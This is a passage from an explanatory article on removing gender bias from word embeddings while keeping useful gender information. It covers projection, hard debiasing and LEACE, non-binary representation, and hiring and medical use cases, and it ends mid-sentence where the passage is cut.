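# Removing gender bias from embeddings without losing useful information: how to do it and how to measure both sides

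## Word embeddings, the gender direction and what debiasing is meant to do

A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, called a vector, so that words with similar meanings have similar vectors. Programs learn these vectors from large collections of text, so the vectors reflect how that text links words to women and men. Some of these links are stereotypes, such as the one between "receptionist" and "female", while others are part of a word's meaning, as with "queen". Debiasing means editing an embedding to remove the stereotypes, but the usual edits remove gender in general.

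Removing gender from word embeddings can also remove useful information. *OSCAR* (Dev, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from natural language inference (NLI), the task of judging whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. The first sentence is "A matriarch sold a watch" and the second is "A woman sold a watch". A matriarch is a woman, so the right answer is entailment. A model built on unedited GloVe vectors, a widely used set of word embeddings from Stanford University, gave entailment a probability of 97%. After the researchers projected gender out of the vectors, the probability of entailment fell to 16% and that of neutral rose to 62%. The remaining 22% went to contradiction, which was therefore more probable than the right answer.

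There was still a good reason to edit the vectors. "The doctor bought a bagel" implies nothing about the doctor's gender, yet the model with unedited vectors gave an 84% probability that it entails "The woman bought a bagel" and a 91% probability that it contradicts "The man bought a bagel". Both pairs should be neutral, so these are errors even though they run against the usual stereotype of doctors as men. Projection reduces mistakes of this kind, but it also broke the link between "matriarch" and "woman".

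### How text becomes vectors

GloVe builds word vectors from counts of how often words occur near each other. For the 2024 edition of the vectors, Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *A New Pair of GloVes*, counted how often each pair of words occurs within ten positions of each other in 11.9 billion words of Wikipedia and newswire text. GloVe then gives every word a vector of 50 to 300 numbers and adjusts the vectors until their dot products track the logarithms of those counts. It uses no definitions, but words that occur near the same words end up with similar vectors, even if they seldom occur next to each other.

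In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, the paper that set off most of the later work, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) noted that "male nurse" is several times more frequent in text than "female nurse", because writers tend to leave common assumptions unsaid. A plain count of word pairs would therefore make "nurse" a male word, but its vector lies closer to "female" because it reflects all the words that appear near "nurse". They studied a word2vec embedding trained on Google News, with 300 numbers for each of its 3 million words and phrases. They had hoped, a little, that text by professional journalists would show less stereotyping, but it didn't.

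The standard measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The dot product u · v multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5 and their dot product is 24, so their cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. The cosine depends only on the vectors' directions, not their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

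GloVe and word2vec are static, meaning that each word has one vector whatever sentence it appears in. The noun "grandfather" therefore has the same vector as the verb in "to grandfather a regulation". Models such as Google's BERT instead compute a new vector for each occurrence of a word, based on the words around it. Current embedding models then merge these vectors into one for a whole passage. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that uses a neural network to produce a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), averages these vectors, and converts the average to a list of 3,072 numbers. The model also places images, audio and video in the same vector space, so a typed query can find a video clip.

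Search generally works this way. The system embeds the query and the documents, then ranks the documents by cosine similarity. Large language models have not made embeddings obsolete. In *The Embedder's Dilemma*, El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee (2026) compared ten language models with 26 embedding models on 37 tasks, and the best of each scored almost the same, at 77.6 and 77.2 points. One pass through the tasks cost $154 with the language model and $0.11 with the embedding model. Language models did better at searches that need reasoning, and embeddings did better at classification. El Assadi and colleagues recommend embeddings as the default for similarity, classification and clustering. According to Carlson and colleagues, static vectors also remain in use where computing power or data is limited and where people want to inspect what a model has learned.

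Researchers now also edit gender in the vectors that language models compute between input and output. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) used language models to screen job applicants. When they added realistic details to the prompt, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, favouring women over men and Black over white candidates. Instructions not to discriminate did not prevent this. The researchers then used an idea close to the one behind the 2016 debiasing method. They averaged the internal vectors for each group, took the difference between the averages as a direction, and neutralised that direction while the model ran. The gap fell below 2.5% in every case. Scores on a general knowledge test dropped by less than 0.5% in some models and by 1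 to 3.7% in the Gemma-3 models.

### Finding the gender direction

Subtracting the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" cancels out much of what the two words share, such as being singular pronouns. The remaining difference is mostly gender, and the line it lies along is the gender direction. Any other word has a position on that line. In the Google News embedding, Bolukbasi and colleagues found "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" at the "she" end of a list of occupations and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" at the "he" end.

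A single pair of words gives a noisy estimate of the gender direction. "Grandmother" minus "grandfather", for example, is not parallel to "gal" minus "guy". Pairs differ in the stereotypes attached to them, words have other meanings (people "man" a station and say "oh man"), and any finite amount of text contains chance variation. The researchers therefore combined ten pairs, including she–he, woman–man, daughter–son and Mary–John. They calculated each word's offset from the midpoint of its pair, then analyzed the offsets with principal component analysis, which finds the line along which a set of points spreads most. A single line explained most of the variation, far more than it would for random vectors, and they took that line as the gender direction.

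They also checked the gender direction against human opinion. Crowd workers in the United States wrote down words that are gendered by definition, such as "waitress", and words that reflect stereotypes, such as "sewing" and "football". The researchers guessed the gender of each word by checking whether its vector lay closer to "she" or to "he". They were right for 92% of the definitional words and 89% of the stereotypical ones. This is good evidence that the direction captures gender as people understand it. It also makes removing only the stereotypes harder, because both kinds of word line up along the same direction.

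The simplest edit, linear projection, subtracts from every vector its component along the gender direction. With v as the gender direction, scaled to length 1, and w as the vector for a word, the edited vector is

w′ = w − (w · v)v

The number w · v is the component of w along v. Multiplying it by v gives the part of w that lies in the gender direction, and subtracting that part from w leaves w′, which has no component along v. Since v has length 1, w′ · v = w · v − (w · v)(v · v) = 0. If v comes from "she" minus "he" alone, w′ therefore has the same dot product with "she" as with "he", so by this measure the word no longer leans toward either.

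For example, an invented embedding might give each word three numbers. The first stands for gender (positive for female), the second for royalty and the third for office work, so the gender direction is v = (1, 0, 0).

| Word | Before projection | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| queen | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0, 0.8, 0) |
| king | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0, 0.8, 0) |
| receptionist | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | (0, 0, 0.8) |

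Projection has removed the lean towards "female" from "receptionist", as intended, but it has removed exactly as much from "queen", raising the cosine between "queen" and "king" from 0.28 to 1. The real words also differ in other ways, so they do not merge completely, but the formula has no term that distinguishes "queen" from "receptionist". *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (2026) makes the same criticism, that projection applies one fixed change to every token, including nouns that refer to a specific person whose gender matters to the sentence.

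The edit can also remove too little. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) recounts an objection from 2020 that gender information is spread over hundreds of directions in the space, so removing one leaves the rest. A projected embedding may therefore lose the link between "matriarch" and "woman" and still contain a lot of stereotyping.

### The aim set in 2016

The stated aim of Bolukbasi and colleagues was to break the association between "receptionist" and "female" while keeping the one between "queen" and "female". They illustrated the practical harm with a hypothetical search for a computer science doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, whose directory held 127 nearly identical student pages. An embedding helps the search engine by linking "PhD student" with "graduate research assistant". But it also places computing terms closer to male names, so if two pages differed only in the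 names John and Mary, John's would rank higher. A small bias in the vectors could therefore put a particular person at a disadvantage.

The paper sets goals for reducing bias and for keeping the embedding useful. To reduce bias, gender-neutral words such as "nurse" should be equally distant from "he" and "she", and gender should no longer affect how neutral words relate to one another. In the unedited embedding, for example, "receptionist" is closer to "softball" than to "football", and by the paper's measure gender accounts for 67% of its similarity to "softball". To keep the embedding useful, debiasing should preserve associations unrelated to gender, such as those among words about football, and definitional associations, in which gender is part of a word's meaning, as between "father" and "man". Projecting the gender direction out of the whole vocabulary cannot preserve definitional associations.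 The paper's method, hard debiasing, tries to preserve them by exempting gendered words from the edit.

An experiment with analogies shows that the gender associations in an embedding include both useful information and stereotypes. The embedding generated 150 word pairs analogous to "she" and "he", and ten crowd workers judged each pair. At least half the workers accepted 72 of the pairs as appropriate, including "queen" and "king", "convent" and "monastery", and "ovarian cancer" and "prostate cancer". At least half saw a stereotype in 29, including "sewing" and "carpentry" and "nurse" and "surgeon". Removing all 150 analogies would therefore eliminate more appropriate ones than stereotypes.

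The 2016 goals do not address statistical associations that are accurate about a population but not part of a word's definition. Most nurses are women, so a link between "nurse" and "female" that matched the measured share of women in nursing would be one such association. Because the goals class "nurse" as neutral, meeting them would remove this link entirely, along with any exaggeration the embedding adds to it.

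### What a two-way gender leaves out

A gender direction built from "she" and "he" treats gender as binary, as does nearly all research on gender bias. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI from the preceding ten years. Of the 151 that study gender, 138 treat it as exclusively binary, and 114 of those list this as a limitation. The usual explanation is that the labelled datasets contain only two genders. An earlier paper, *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution* (Cao and Daumé, 2019), surveyed 150 language-processing papers and found that only 5.6% explicitly included non-binary identities. There is research on bias against transgender and non-binary people, but *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (2025) points out that it is mostly labelled separately from work on "gender bias".

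Part of the problem is the training text, which rarely contains non-binary pronouns. *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* (Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues, 2021) reports over 15 million uses of "he" in the English Wikipedia, 4.8 million of "she" and about 4,500 of "xe", a pronoun that some non-binary people use. Most of those 4,500 were the name of an organisation. In GloVe, the nearest neighbours of "xe" are therefore fragments such as "gtx" and "xf", and "ze", another non-binary pronoun, is close to Polish words. The 2014 GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia and newswire have no entry for "nonbinary"; the 2024 edition added one.

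Where the words do have vectors, Dev and colleagues measured these cosine similarities with occupations in GloVe:

| Word | doctor | engineer | nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | 0.809 | 0.551 | 0.616 |
| woman | 0.791 | 0.409 | 0.746 |
| transman | −0.062 | −0.152 | −0.095 |
| transwoman | −0.088 | −0.271 | 0.050 |
| nonbinary | 0.037 | −0.243 | 0.129 |

Conventional debiasing works on the gap between "man" and "woman", which for "doctor" is 0.018. The gap between "woman" and "nonbinary" for the same word is about 0.75. The low values in the bottom rows reflect how rarely those words occur, not an absence of bias. The associations their vectors do contain are often hostile. For example, the adjectives closest to "transman" include "dishonest" and "careless".

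Context-dependent models have a related fault. The same researchers gave BERT pairs of sentences about one person, with the person's pronoun in the first sentence and a blank for the pronoun in the second. After "his", BERT filled in "he" 86% of the time. After "their", it filled in "they" 52% of the time, and after "xir" it never produced "xe". A score based on "he" and "she" would not detect the errors with "they" and "xe".

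Adding a third point to the scale would not be enough. Dev and colleagues surveyed 19 non-binary people familiar with AI and argue, based partly on their answers, that grouping all non-binary genders into one category causes its own harm. They also doubt that language models should represent gender as fixed, separate values at all, because a person's gender and the words for it can change over time.

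## Deciding which gender associations to remove and which to keep

Before choosing a method, anyone who edits an embedding has to decide which gender associations to remove and which to keep. Measuring the remaining bias requires a list of associations to remove, and measuring the retained information requires a list of those to keep. Two teams with different lists can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same edited embedding.

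### Four classes of words

*Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings* (Kaneko and Bollegala, 2019) divides the vocabulary into four non-overlapping classes and trains a neural network to treat each class differently.

| Class | What the edit should do | Words used in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Feminine | Keep the link to women | 223, from an earlier research list |
| Masculine | Keep the link to men | 223, from the same source |
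| Gender-neutral | Keep the word neutral | 1,031 common English words that two annotators judged neutral |
| Stereotypical | Remove the link to gender | 166 occupations from Bolukbasi and colleagues |

Words such as "beard" and "bikini" should keep their gender associations, which could be useful to a recommendation system. The associations to remove are those of words such as "nurse", "homemaker", "doctor" and "programmer".

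Under these classes, the edit is supposed to keep some statistical associations with gender as well as definitional ones. "Father" is male by definition, while "beard" is associated with men because they are far more likely to grow one, and the edit should keep both associations. "Nurse" also has a statistical association with gender, but it belongs to the stereotypical class, which Kaneko and Bollegala define as words that are unfairly gendered. Separating "nurse" from "beard" therefore requires a judgment about harm. Few people would dispute that judgment for "beard", but occupations are harder because an association can be accurate and still do damage, and the four classes have no separate place for such associations.

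Mistakes in the lists carry over into the embedding. Hard debiasing uses a classifier to identify gendered words, which it exempts from debiasing. Kaneko and Bollegala point out that if the classifier wrongly identifies a stereotypical word as gendered, the word keeps its stereotype.

### How well embeddings match real statistics

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, tested whether word vectors contain facts about the workforce. They took GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion tokens of web text and gave each occupation w a score:

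s(w) = (average cosine with female words − average cosine with male words) / σ

The female words were eight terms such as "woman", "sister" and "hers", and the male words were their eight counterparts. σ is the standard deviation of all 16 cosines. Suppose "librarian" had an average cosine of 0.30 with the female words and 0.20 with the male words, and σ was 0.08. Its score would be (0.30 − 0.20)/0.08 = 1.25, which means it is associated more with women.

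The researchers compared the scores of 50 occupations with the percentage of women in each, using US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for 2015. The correlation was 0.90, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. They had to shorten some job titles to a single word, so "chemical engineer" became "engineer". They also scored 50 names that both women and men use, such as Kelly and Jamie, and compared the scores with the 1990 US census, which gave a correlation of 0.84.

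The match is weaker in a British study. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (Sutton, Lansdall-Welfare and Cristianini, 2018) compared gender associations in GloVe vectors, trained on Wikipedia and newswire, with official UK statistics for 62 occupations and found a correlation of 0.57. Some words matched badly. "Secretary", for example, was among the occupations most associated with men, probably because news reports mention so many secretaries of state. Projecting gender out of the vectors removed most of the information about who does which job, and the correlation fell to 0.178, which was no longer statistically significant.

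Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017) covered a much longer period in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*. They averaged the vectors of words for women, did the same for men, and measured how much closer each occupation lay to one average than to the other. For the Google News embedding, this measure explained 46% of the variation in women's share of US occupations in 2015, expressed in log-odds (a correlation of about 0.68). They then repeated the comparison with nine embeddings, each trained on text from one decade between 1910 and 1990, and census data for the same decade. The relationship was significant every time and stable across decades, with a score of −0.05 always corresponding to a workforce that was about 12% women. From the 1950s to the 1990s, the average lean towards men shrank as women's share of these occupations grew.

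The three studies used different occupations, texts and scores, so we can't conclude from the gap between 0.90 and 0.57 that British statistics are harder to recover. A high correlation also does not rule out exaggeration, because doubling the lean of every occupation in an embedding would not change its correlation with the workforce. Garg and colleagues found that occupations with about equal numbers of women and men had almost no lean, which is somewhat reassuring. But they also found that the embedding followed people's stereotypes about jobs more closely than it followed the actual shares. The link between "nurse" and "female" is therefore probably part fact and part stereotype.

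### Whether accurate associations should stay

Caliskan and colleagues argue for keeping the associations and preventing harm when a system acts on them. They use "bias" for any learned association, including harmless ones such as flowers being more pleasant than insects, and reserve "prejudice" for the unacceptable ones. They compare an embedding to perception, and say that editing it alters the system's perception rather than its behavior and leaves it with an incomplete picture of the world. They add that prejudice can return through other words that correlate with gender, and that what counts as prejudice varies between cultures and changes over time, so an edit to the vectors will go out of date.

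Some tasks also need the associations. Caliskan and colleagues give the example of analysing historical job advertisements to work out whether more men or women did the work. Debiasing the vectors first would also have erased a finding by Garg and colleagues, that "hysterical" was among the five words most associated with women in 1920 but was outside the top 100 by 1990.

The weakness of this position is that somebody has to build the correction. Caliskan and colleagues concede that their approach has no straightforward algorithm. They suggest combining learned associations with explicit rules, much as a person can know a stereotype and choose not to act on it. They call for a long research programme to develop such systems. In some products, a simple correction is enough. Turkish has one pronoun for "he" and "she", and in 2016 Google Translate turned "O bir doktor" into "He is a doctor"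 and "O bir hemşire" into "She is a nurse". The gender associations in the word vectors almost perfectly predicted which pronoun the translation would use. Google later began offering both a feminine and a masculine translation where the original is ambiguous, which does not require editing an embedding.

Many teams build on embeddings published by others without checking them for bias or knowing how to correct it. Kaneko and Bollegala therefore argue that embeddings should be debiased before they reach any system that interacts with people or makes decisions affecting them. They cite legal and ethical obligations not to discriminate. The argument applies even when the associations are accurate, because an accurate average for a group can still lead to an unfair decision about one of its members.

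A third option is to decide separately for each task. Caliskan and colleagues accept this too, writing that "remedies must be tailored to applications", so they mainly object to making debiasing the default. The right choice for the same embedding can be very different when it is used to rank job applicants than when it is used to predict disease.

### Ranking job applicants

Suppose a hospital ranks applicants for nursing jobs by how similar their applications are to the job description. There are 1,000 applicants, 900 women and 100 men, and 80% of each group are qualified. Women are 90% of the qualified applicants (720 of 800), so a link between "nurse" and "female" is accurate. But a man who applies is as likely to be qualified as a woman. If the ranking uses the link, it will place men below equally qualified women, because it would be using the share of women among nurses as evidence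 about a particular man's ability.

Definitional associations can cause the same trouble. Hard debiasing would keep the gender component of "waitress", but on a job application, two years as a waitress should count the same as two years as a waiter. For this use, the list of associations to remove should include definitional ones as well as statistical and stereotypical ones.

Under all three positions, gender should not affect the ranking. Caliskan and colleagues say that occupational stereotypes would be bad for judging applicants. The positions differ on where to intervene. The hiring experiments by Karvonen and Marks favour editing the vectors, which worked where instructions had failed. The researchers made the edit only while the model was running, so it applied to one task and left the model unchanged for everyone else. An employer would still need to check the final ranking, because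 other words in an application can reveal gender.

### Predicting disease

In medicine, a correct answer often does depend on gender. *Benchmarking bias in embeddings of healthcare AI models* (2025) notes that at least 99% of breast cancer cases occur in women. Drugs can also act differently. In 2022, Agmon, Gillis and colleagues, in *Gender-sensitive word embeddings for healthcare*, gave the example of the sleeping pill zolpidem. Only after its release did a study find that women take longer to clear it from their bodies, which can impair their driving the next day. (Both papers treat gender as binary, and Agmon and colleagues list this as a limitation that comes from the medical datasets.)

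However, the strength of these associations in medical text is not always right. Agmon and colleagues compared clinical trial participants with the patients of Maccabi, a large Israeli healthcare provider. Women were 51% of the patients with liver cirrhosis but only 30% of the trial participants. For fibromyalgia, a condition that causes widespread pain, they were 56% of the patients but 92% of the participants. An embedding trained on reports of those trials could therefore link fibromyalgia to women far too strongly. Whoever writes the keep list should use patient figures rather than how often the text mentions women.

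Agmon and colleagues responded by giving more weight to research on women. They trained one embedding on 16,772 abstracts of clinical trials, using each abstract once. For a second, "gender-sensitive" embedding, they dropped abstracts of trials with no women, used those with up to 10 women once, repeated those with 11 to 100 women ten times, and repeated those with more than 100 women twenty times. They tested how well a classifier could use each embedding to predict which diseases tend to occur together in women. The gender-sensitive embedding raised the AUROC from 0.81 to 0.86. (AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) Predictions improved significantly for 77 of 265 diseases and got worse for two, Alzheimer's disease and gastroenteritis.

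Predictions for individual hospital patients improved less. For women, the AUROC for unplanned returns to intensive care rose from 0.67 to 0.69, and the average error in predicting the length of a hospital stay fell from 4.66 to 4.59 days. Predictions for men also improved slightly. These results support collecting better information about women, but we can't infer from them the effect of removing gender, because neither embedding had been debiased.

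In *Leveraging Temporal Trends for Training Contextual Word Embeddings to Address Bias*, Agmon, Singer and Radinsky (2024) tested removal on a small version of BERT that they had trained on clinical trial abstracts. They removed gender with repeated projections, which lowered a linear classifier's accuracy at telling "feminine" from "masculine" names of diseases and drugs from 93% to 37%. Predictions of returns to intensive care got worse, and predictions of length of stay became worse than those from a BERT model with no medical training.

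This is the most direct evidence against removing gender from clinical embeddings, but it is not conclusive. The researchers ran 35 rounds of projection on vectors of only 128 numbers, and acknowledge that this may have damaged medical meaning in general. The prediction models also received patients' demographic details as a separate input, presumably including gender, as in the 2022 study. So the loss probably came from changing the vectors for diseases and drugs rather than from hiding the patient's gender, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of lost gender information from that of other damage.

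The same paper offers an alternative that keeps gender information. Because trials have included more women over time, the researchers trained BERT to make its vectors for abstracts from 2010–2013 resemble those from 2016–2018. The AUROC for predicting returns to intensive care rose from 0.62 to 0.64 for women and from 0.64 to 0.66 for men.

A medical system that keeps gender should still remove some gender associations. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025) compared summaries of care notes that were identical except for the person's gender. Google's Gemma model listed "delirium, chest infection, and Covid-19" when the notes described a man, but wrote "health complications" when they described a woman. No fact about disease justifies that difference, so it should be removed. The problem also affects predictions. *Hurtful words* (2020) tested classifiers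 built on a clinical version of BERT on more than 50 prediction tasks and found significant differences in performance, often in favour of the majority group by gender, ethnicity, language or insurance status.

### Difference awareness

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, tested whether language models recognise when a difference between groups matters. Of the 37 fairness benchmarks they reviewed, 32 give a model a higher score for treating all groups alike. A model can do well on these benchmarks and still give wrong answers, such as denying that the US military draft applies only to men.

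Wang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of test. Descriptive tests concern facts, such as whether women are overrepresented in an occupation. Normative tests concern what should happen, such as whether an employer should try to recruit more people from a particular group. Correlation tests measure an association without specifying whether it should match the world as it is or as it ought to be. Measuring how close "nurse" lies to "female" is a correlation test, and the score has no clear meaning until someone has decided what the embedding is for. Even an unflattering stereotype can be useful, because a model has to know that people associate women with shopping in order to recognise the stereotype, as Wang and colleagues point out.

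Their own suite contains eight benchmarks of 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. In half of the questions the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them the same. Two scores summarise the results:

DiffAware = A / (A + B + C)

CtxtAware = A / (A + D + E)

A, B and C cover the 1,000 questions where a difference between the groups matters. A counts the answers that pick the right group, B those that pick the wrong group and C those that see no difference. D and E cover the other 1,000 questions, where both groups should be treated alike, and count the answers that pick one group or the other. If a model gets 600 of the first thousand right and wrongly picks a group in 200 of the second thousand, its DiffAware score is 600/1,000 = 0.6 and its CtxtAware score is 600/800 = 0.75. The two scores have to be read together, because a model that always distinguished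 between the groups, and always picked the right one where it mattered, would have a perfect DiffAware score but a CtxtAware score of only 0.5.

Wang and colleagues tested ten models from 2024. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on established fairness tests but seldom reached 0.75 on the new scores. Adding instructions to be unbiased lowered DiffAware in nearly every case. Some models switched from the correct answer, that women were overrepresented in an occupation, to the answer that neither gender was. Sutton and colleagues found the same kind of loss after projection, but here nobody had edited the model. Prompts that encouraged attention to differences could raise DiffAware but lower CtxtAware. The benchmarks combine gender with race, religion and other characteristics, so they do not give a separate score for gender. Half of them rest on US law or statistics.

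According to Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, models may be able to recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is the simpler rule. They split the task into two steps, in which the model first decides whether the situation calls for treating the groups differently and then answers the question. They tested this on ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, and the four normative benchmarks. It gave the best DiffAware score in 28 of the 40 combinations, ahead of asking the model to review its answer or giving it definitions and examples. DiffAware does not penalise a model for identifying differences where there are none, so this result alone does not show better judgment overall. They also found that supplying the correct answer to the first step did not always improve the second.

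### Writing the keep and remove lists

The same order of questions works for an embedding, first whether gender matters to the task and then what to do with each association.

1. **Describe the use.** "Ranking applicants for nursing jobs" is specific enough, while "general use" is not. Ask whether a correct result would change if the person's gender changed and everything else stayed the same. If it would not, any association that could affect the result belongs on the remove list, even if it is accurate or part of a word's meaning.

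2. **Collect the words and the evidence.** Start with words that the system will actually encounter, such as job titles, diagnoses and names. Use a dictionary for definitional associations and ask people about stereotypes, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did. For statistical associations, record the figure with its source, country and year. *Benchmarking bias in embeddings of healthcare AI models* provides a good model, since it took its medical terms from government or peer-reviewed sources and used only terms that had a GloVe vector.

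3. **Check for other meanings.** A static embedding gives "secretary" one vector for the office worker and the cabinet minister. Garg and colleagues left "conductor" out of some comparisons because it could refer to trains or music. Words like these make poor test cases unless the model takes context into account.

4. **Sort each association and write down why.** Two people should do this separately and then discuss their disagreements, which will show where the lists depend on values more than facts. If an association is real but the text exaggerates it, put it on the keep list with the strength it ought to have.

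5. **Set some words aside and date the lists.** Words that nobody used to make the edit give a fairer test of it. The lists will also need revision as the workforce, medical evidence and ideas about fairness change.

For the two uses above, part of the result might look like this:

| Association with "female" | Ranking job applicants | Predicting disease |
|---|---|---|
| "waitress" | Remove: the experience is the same as a waiter's | Keep: it is part of the word's meaning |
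| "nurse" | Remove: it is not evidence of ability | Remove: a job title should not stand in for the patient's gender |
| "breast cancer" | Remove: it is irrelevant to the job | Keep: at least 99% of cases are in women |
| "fibromyalgia" | Remove: it is irrelevant to the job | Keep, but weaken it to match patient data |
| Vague descriptions of illness | Remove | Remove: they can hide women's health needs |

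The columns conflict, so one edited embedding cannot serve both purposes. An organisation that needs both should keep the original vectors and make a separate edited copy for each use.

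## Why removing gender also removes accurate information, and how to estimate the loss

Linear projection cannot tell the associations to keep from the ones to remove, as the example of "queen" and "receptionist" showed, so a list of associations to keep is of little use with this method. Another invented embedding with three coordinates shows how to predict the loss. The first coordinate is again gender, and the other two hold the rest of a word's meaning. "Woman" is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and "man" is (−0.8, 0.6, 0).

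| Word | Vector | Similarity to "woman" / "man" before projection | Similarity to "woman" / "man" after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| matriarch | (0.6, 0.5, 0.624) | 0.78 / −0.18 | 0.625 / 0.625 |
| nurse | (0.4, 0, 0.917) | 0.32 / −0.32 | 0 / 0 |

All four vectors have length 1, so the cosine before projection is the dot product. For "matriarch" and "woman" it is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.78. Projection sets the first coordinate to zero, which turns both "woman" and "man" into (0, 0.6, 0). "Matriarch" becomes (0, 0.5, 0.624), which has length 0.8, so its cosine with either word is 0.3/(0.6 × 0.8) = 0.625.

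Removing gender made "nurse" neutral, as intended, but it also made "matriarch" neutral and raised its similarity to "man" from −0.18 to 0.625. A similar change probably explains why the model no longer identified a matriarch as a woman in the matriarch sentence test.

We could have predicted this loss from the original vectors. The gap between a word's similarity to "woman" and its similarity to "man" is 1.6 times its first coordinate, which gives 0.96 for "matriarch" and 0.64 for "nurse". Projection removes the whole gap from every word, so words with the strongest gender component lose the most, and many of those are gendered by definition. Removing only a fraction of the first coordinate would shrink both gaps by that same fraction.

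Hard debiasing avoids this loss for single words by exempting a list of them. But current embedding models produce one vector for a whole biography or medical record, and nobody can write such a list for documents. For these vectors, the loss depends on how closely the useful information is associated with gender across the dataset.

### Linear guardedness

Suppose each vector x in a dataset has a label z, which is 1 for women and 0 for men. The vectors linearly guard gender if no linear predictor can use them to guess z better than a constant guess would. This is the case exactly when every coordinate has zero covariance with gender. For coordinate i, the covariance is

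Cov(xᵢ, z) = p(1 − p) × (women's average of xᵢ − men's average of xᵢ)

where p is the share of women. If half the people are women and a coordinate averages 0.3 for women and 0.1 for men, the covariance is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. Zero covariance therefore means that women and men have the same average vector.

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proved that if the average vectors for each gender are equal, no linear predictor of gender can do better than a constant guess. A linear predictor's score is a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant, so equal average vectors give equal average scores. With any convex loss, such as squared error, replacing every score within a gender with that gender's average never increases the average loss. Since the averages are equal, this replacement gives everyone the same score, so a constant guess does at least as well as the original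 predictor.

The guarantee does not extend to nonlinear predictors. Suppose a coordinate is 0 for every man and either 1 or −1, equally often, for women. Both groups average 0, so a linear predictor cannot use it to predict gender, but squaring the coordinate reveals everyone's gender. The guarantee also holds only for the data used to fit the edit, so on new data the two groups' averages will be close but not identical.

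### LEACE, the smallest linear edit

Many edits achieve linear guardedness, including the useless one of setting every vector to zero. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the linear edit that achieves it with the smallest average squared change to the vectors:

r(x) = x − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Here μ is the average vector and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the coordinates vary together. Reading the formula from the right, LEACE first centres the vectors and "whitens" them, which means changing the coordinates so that they are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. P then picks out the component along the line between women's and men's averages in the whitened space. Multiplying by Σ^(1/2) converts this component back to the original coordinates, and LEACE subtracts it. If the data are already centred and white, centring, whitening and converting back change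 nothing, so LEACE is the same as plain projection along the difference between the averages, as Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) show in *MidSteer*.

Whitening makes a difference when coordinates are correlated. Take two coordinates, each with average 0 and variance 1, and a correlation of 0.8 between them. Women and men differ on average only in the first. Plain projection sets the first coordinate to zero, for an average squared change of 1. LEACE replaces it with 0.8 times the second coordinate, which is the best linear prediction of the first from the second. The replacement has the same average for women and men because the second coordinate does. The average squared change is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. LEACE changes the vector (1, 0.5) to (0.4, 0.5), while plain projection changes it to (0, 0.5).

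However, a smaller change does not always keep more information. In this example, both edits leave only what the second coordinate contains. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) proved a general version of this in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, which introduced a related method called SPLICE. If two projections remove the same directions, a linear classifier refitted on the edited vectors will make the same predictions after either one, as long as it is trained without a penalty on large weights. The size of the edit matters mostly when the system that uses the vectors stays unchanged.

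The loss from using LEACE varies in practice. Belrose and colleagues removed gender from BERT vectors for *Bias in Bios*, a dataset of biographies labelled with 28 professions and a binary gender. Accuracy at predicting profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. The true-positive-rate gap, which is the difference between women and men in how often the classifier correctly identifies members of a profession, fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the classifier, accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the gap rose again to 0.158.

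Holstege and colleagues applied LEACE to the last layer of Llama language models and measured how stereotypes and factual gender affected whether the models continued a sentence with "he" or "she". In Llama 2 7B, each one-point increase in a profession's male-stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.59 before the edit and 0.85 after it, where 1 means no effect. The multiplier for factual gender, which distinguishes "waiter" from "waitress", fell from 15.71 to 12.14 in Llama 2 7B and from 19.02 to 7.68 in Llama 3 8B. LEACE removed most of the stereotype in both models, but how much factual information it also removed depended heavily on the model.

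### Why an accurate association makes a conflict unavoidable

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved that some of this damage does not come from a poor choice of method. Their result concerns a useful label, such as a diagnosis, that is associated with the attribute to be removed. They measure the association as

β = share of group 1 with the label − share of group 0 with the label

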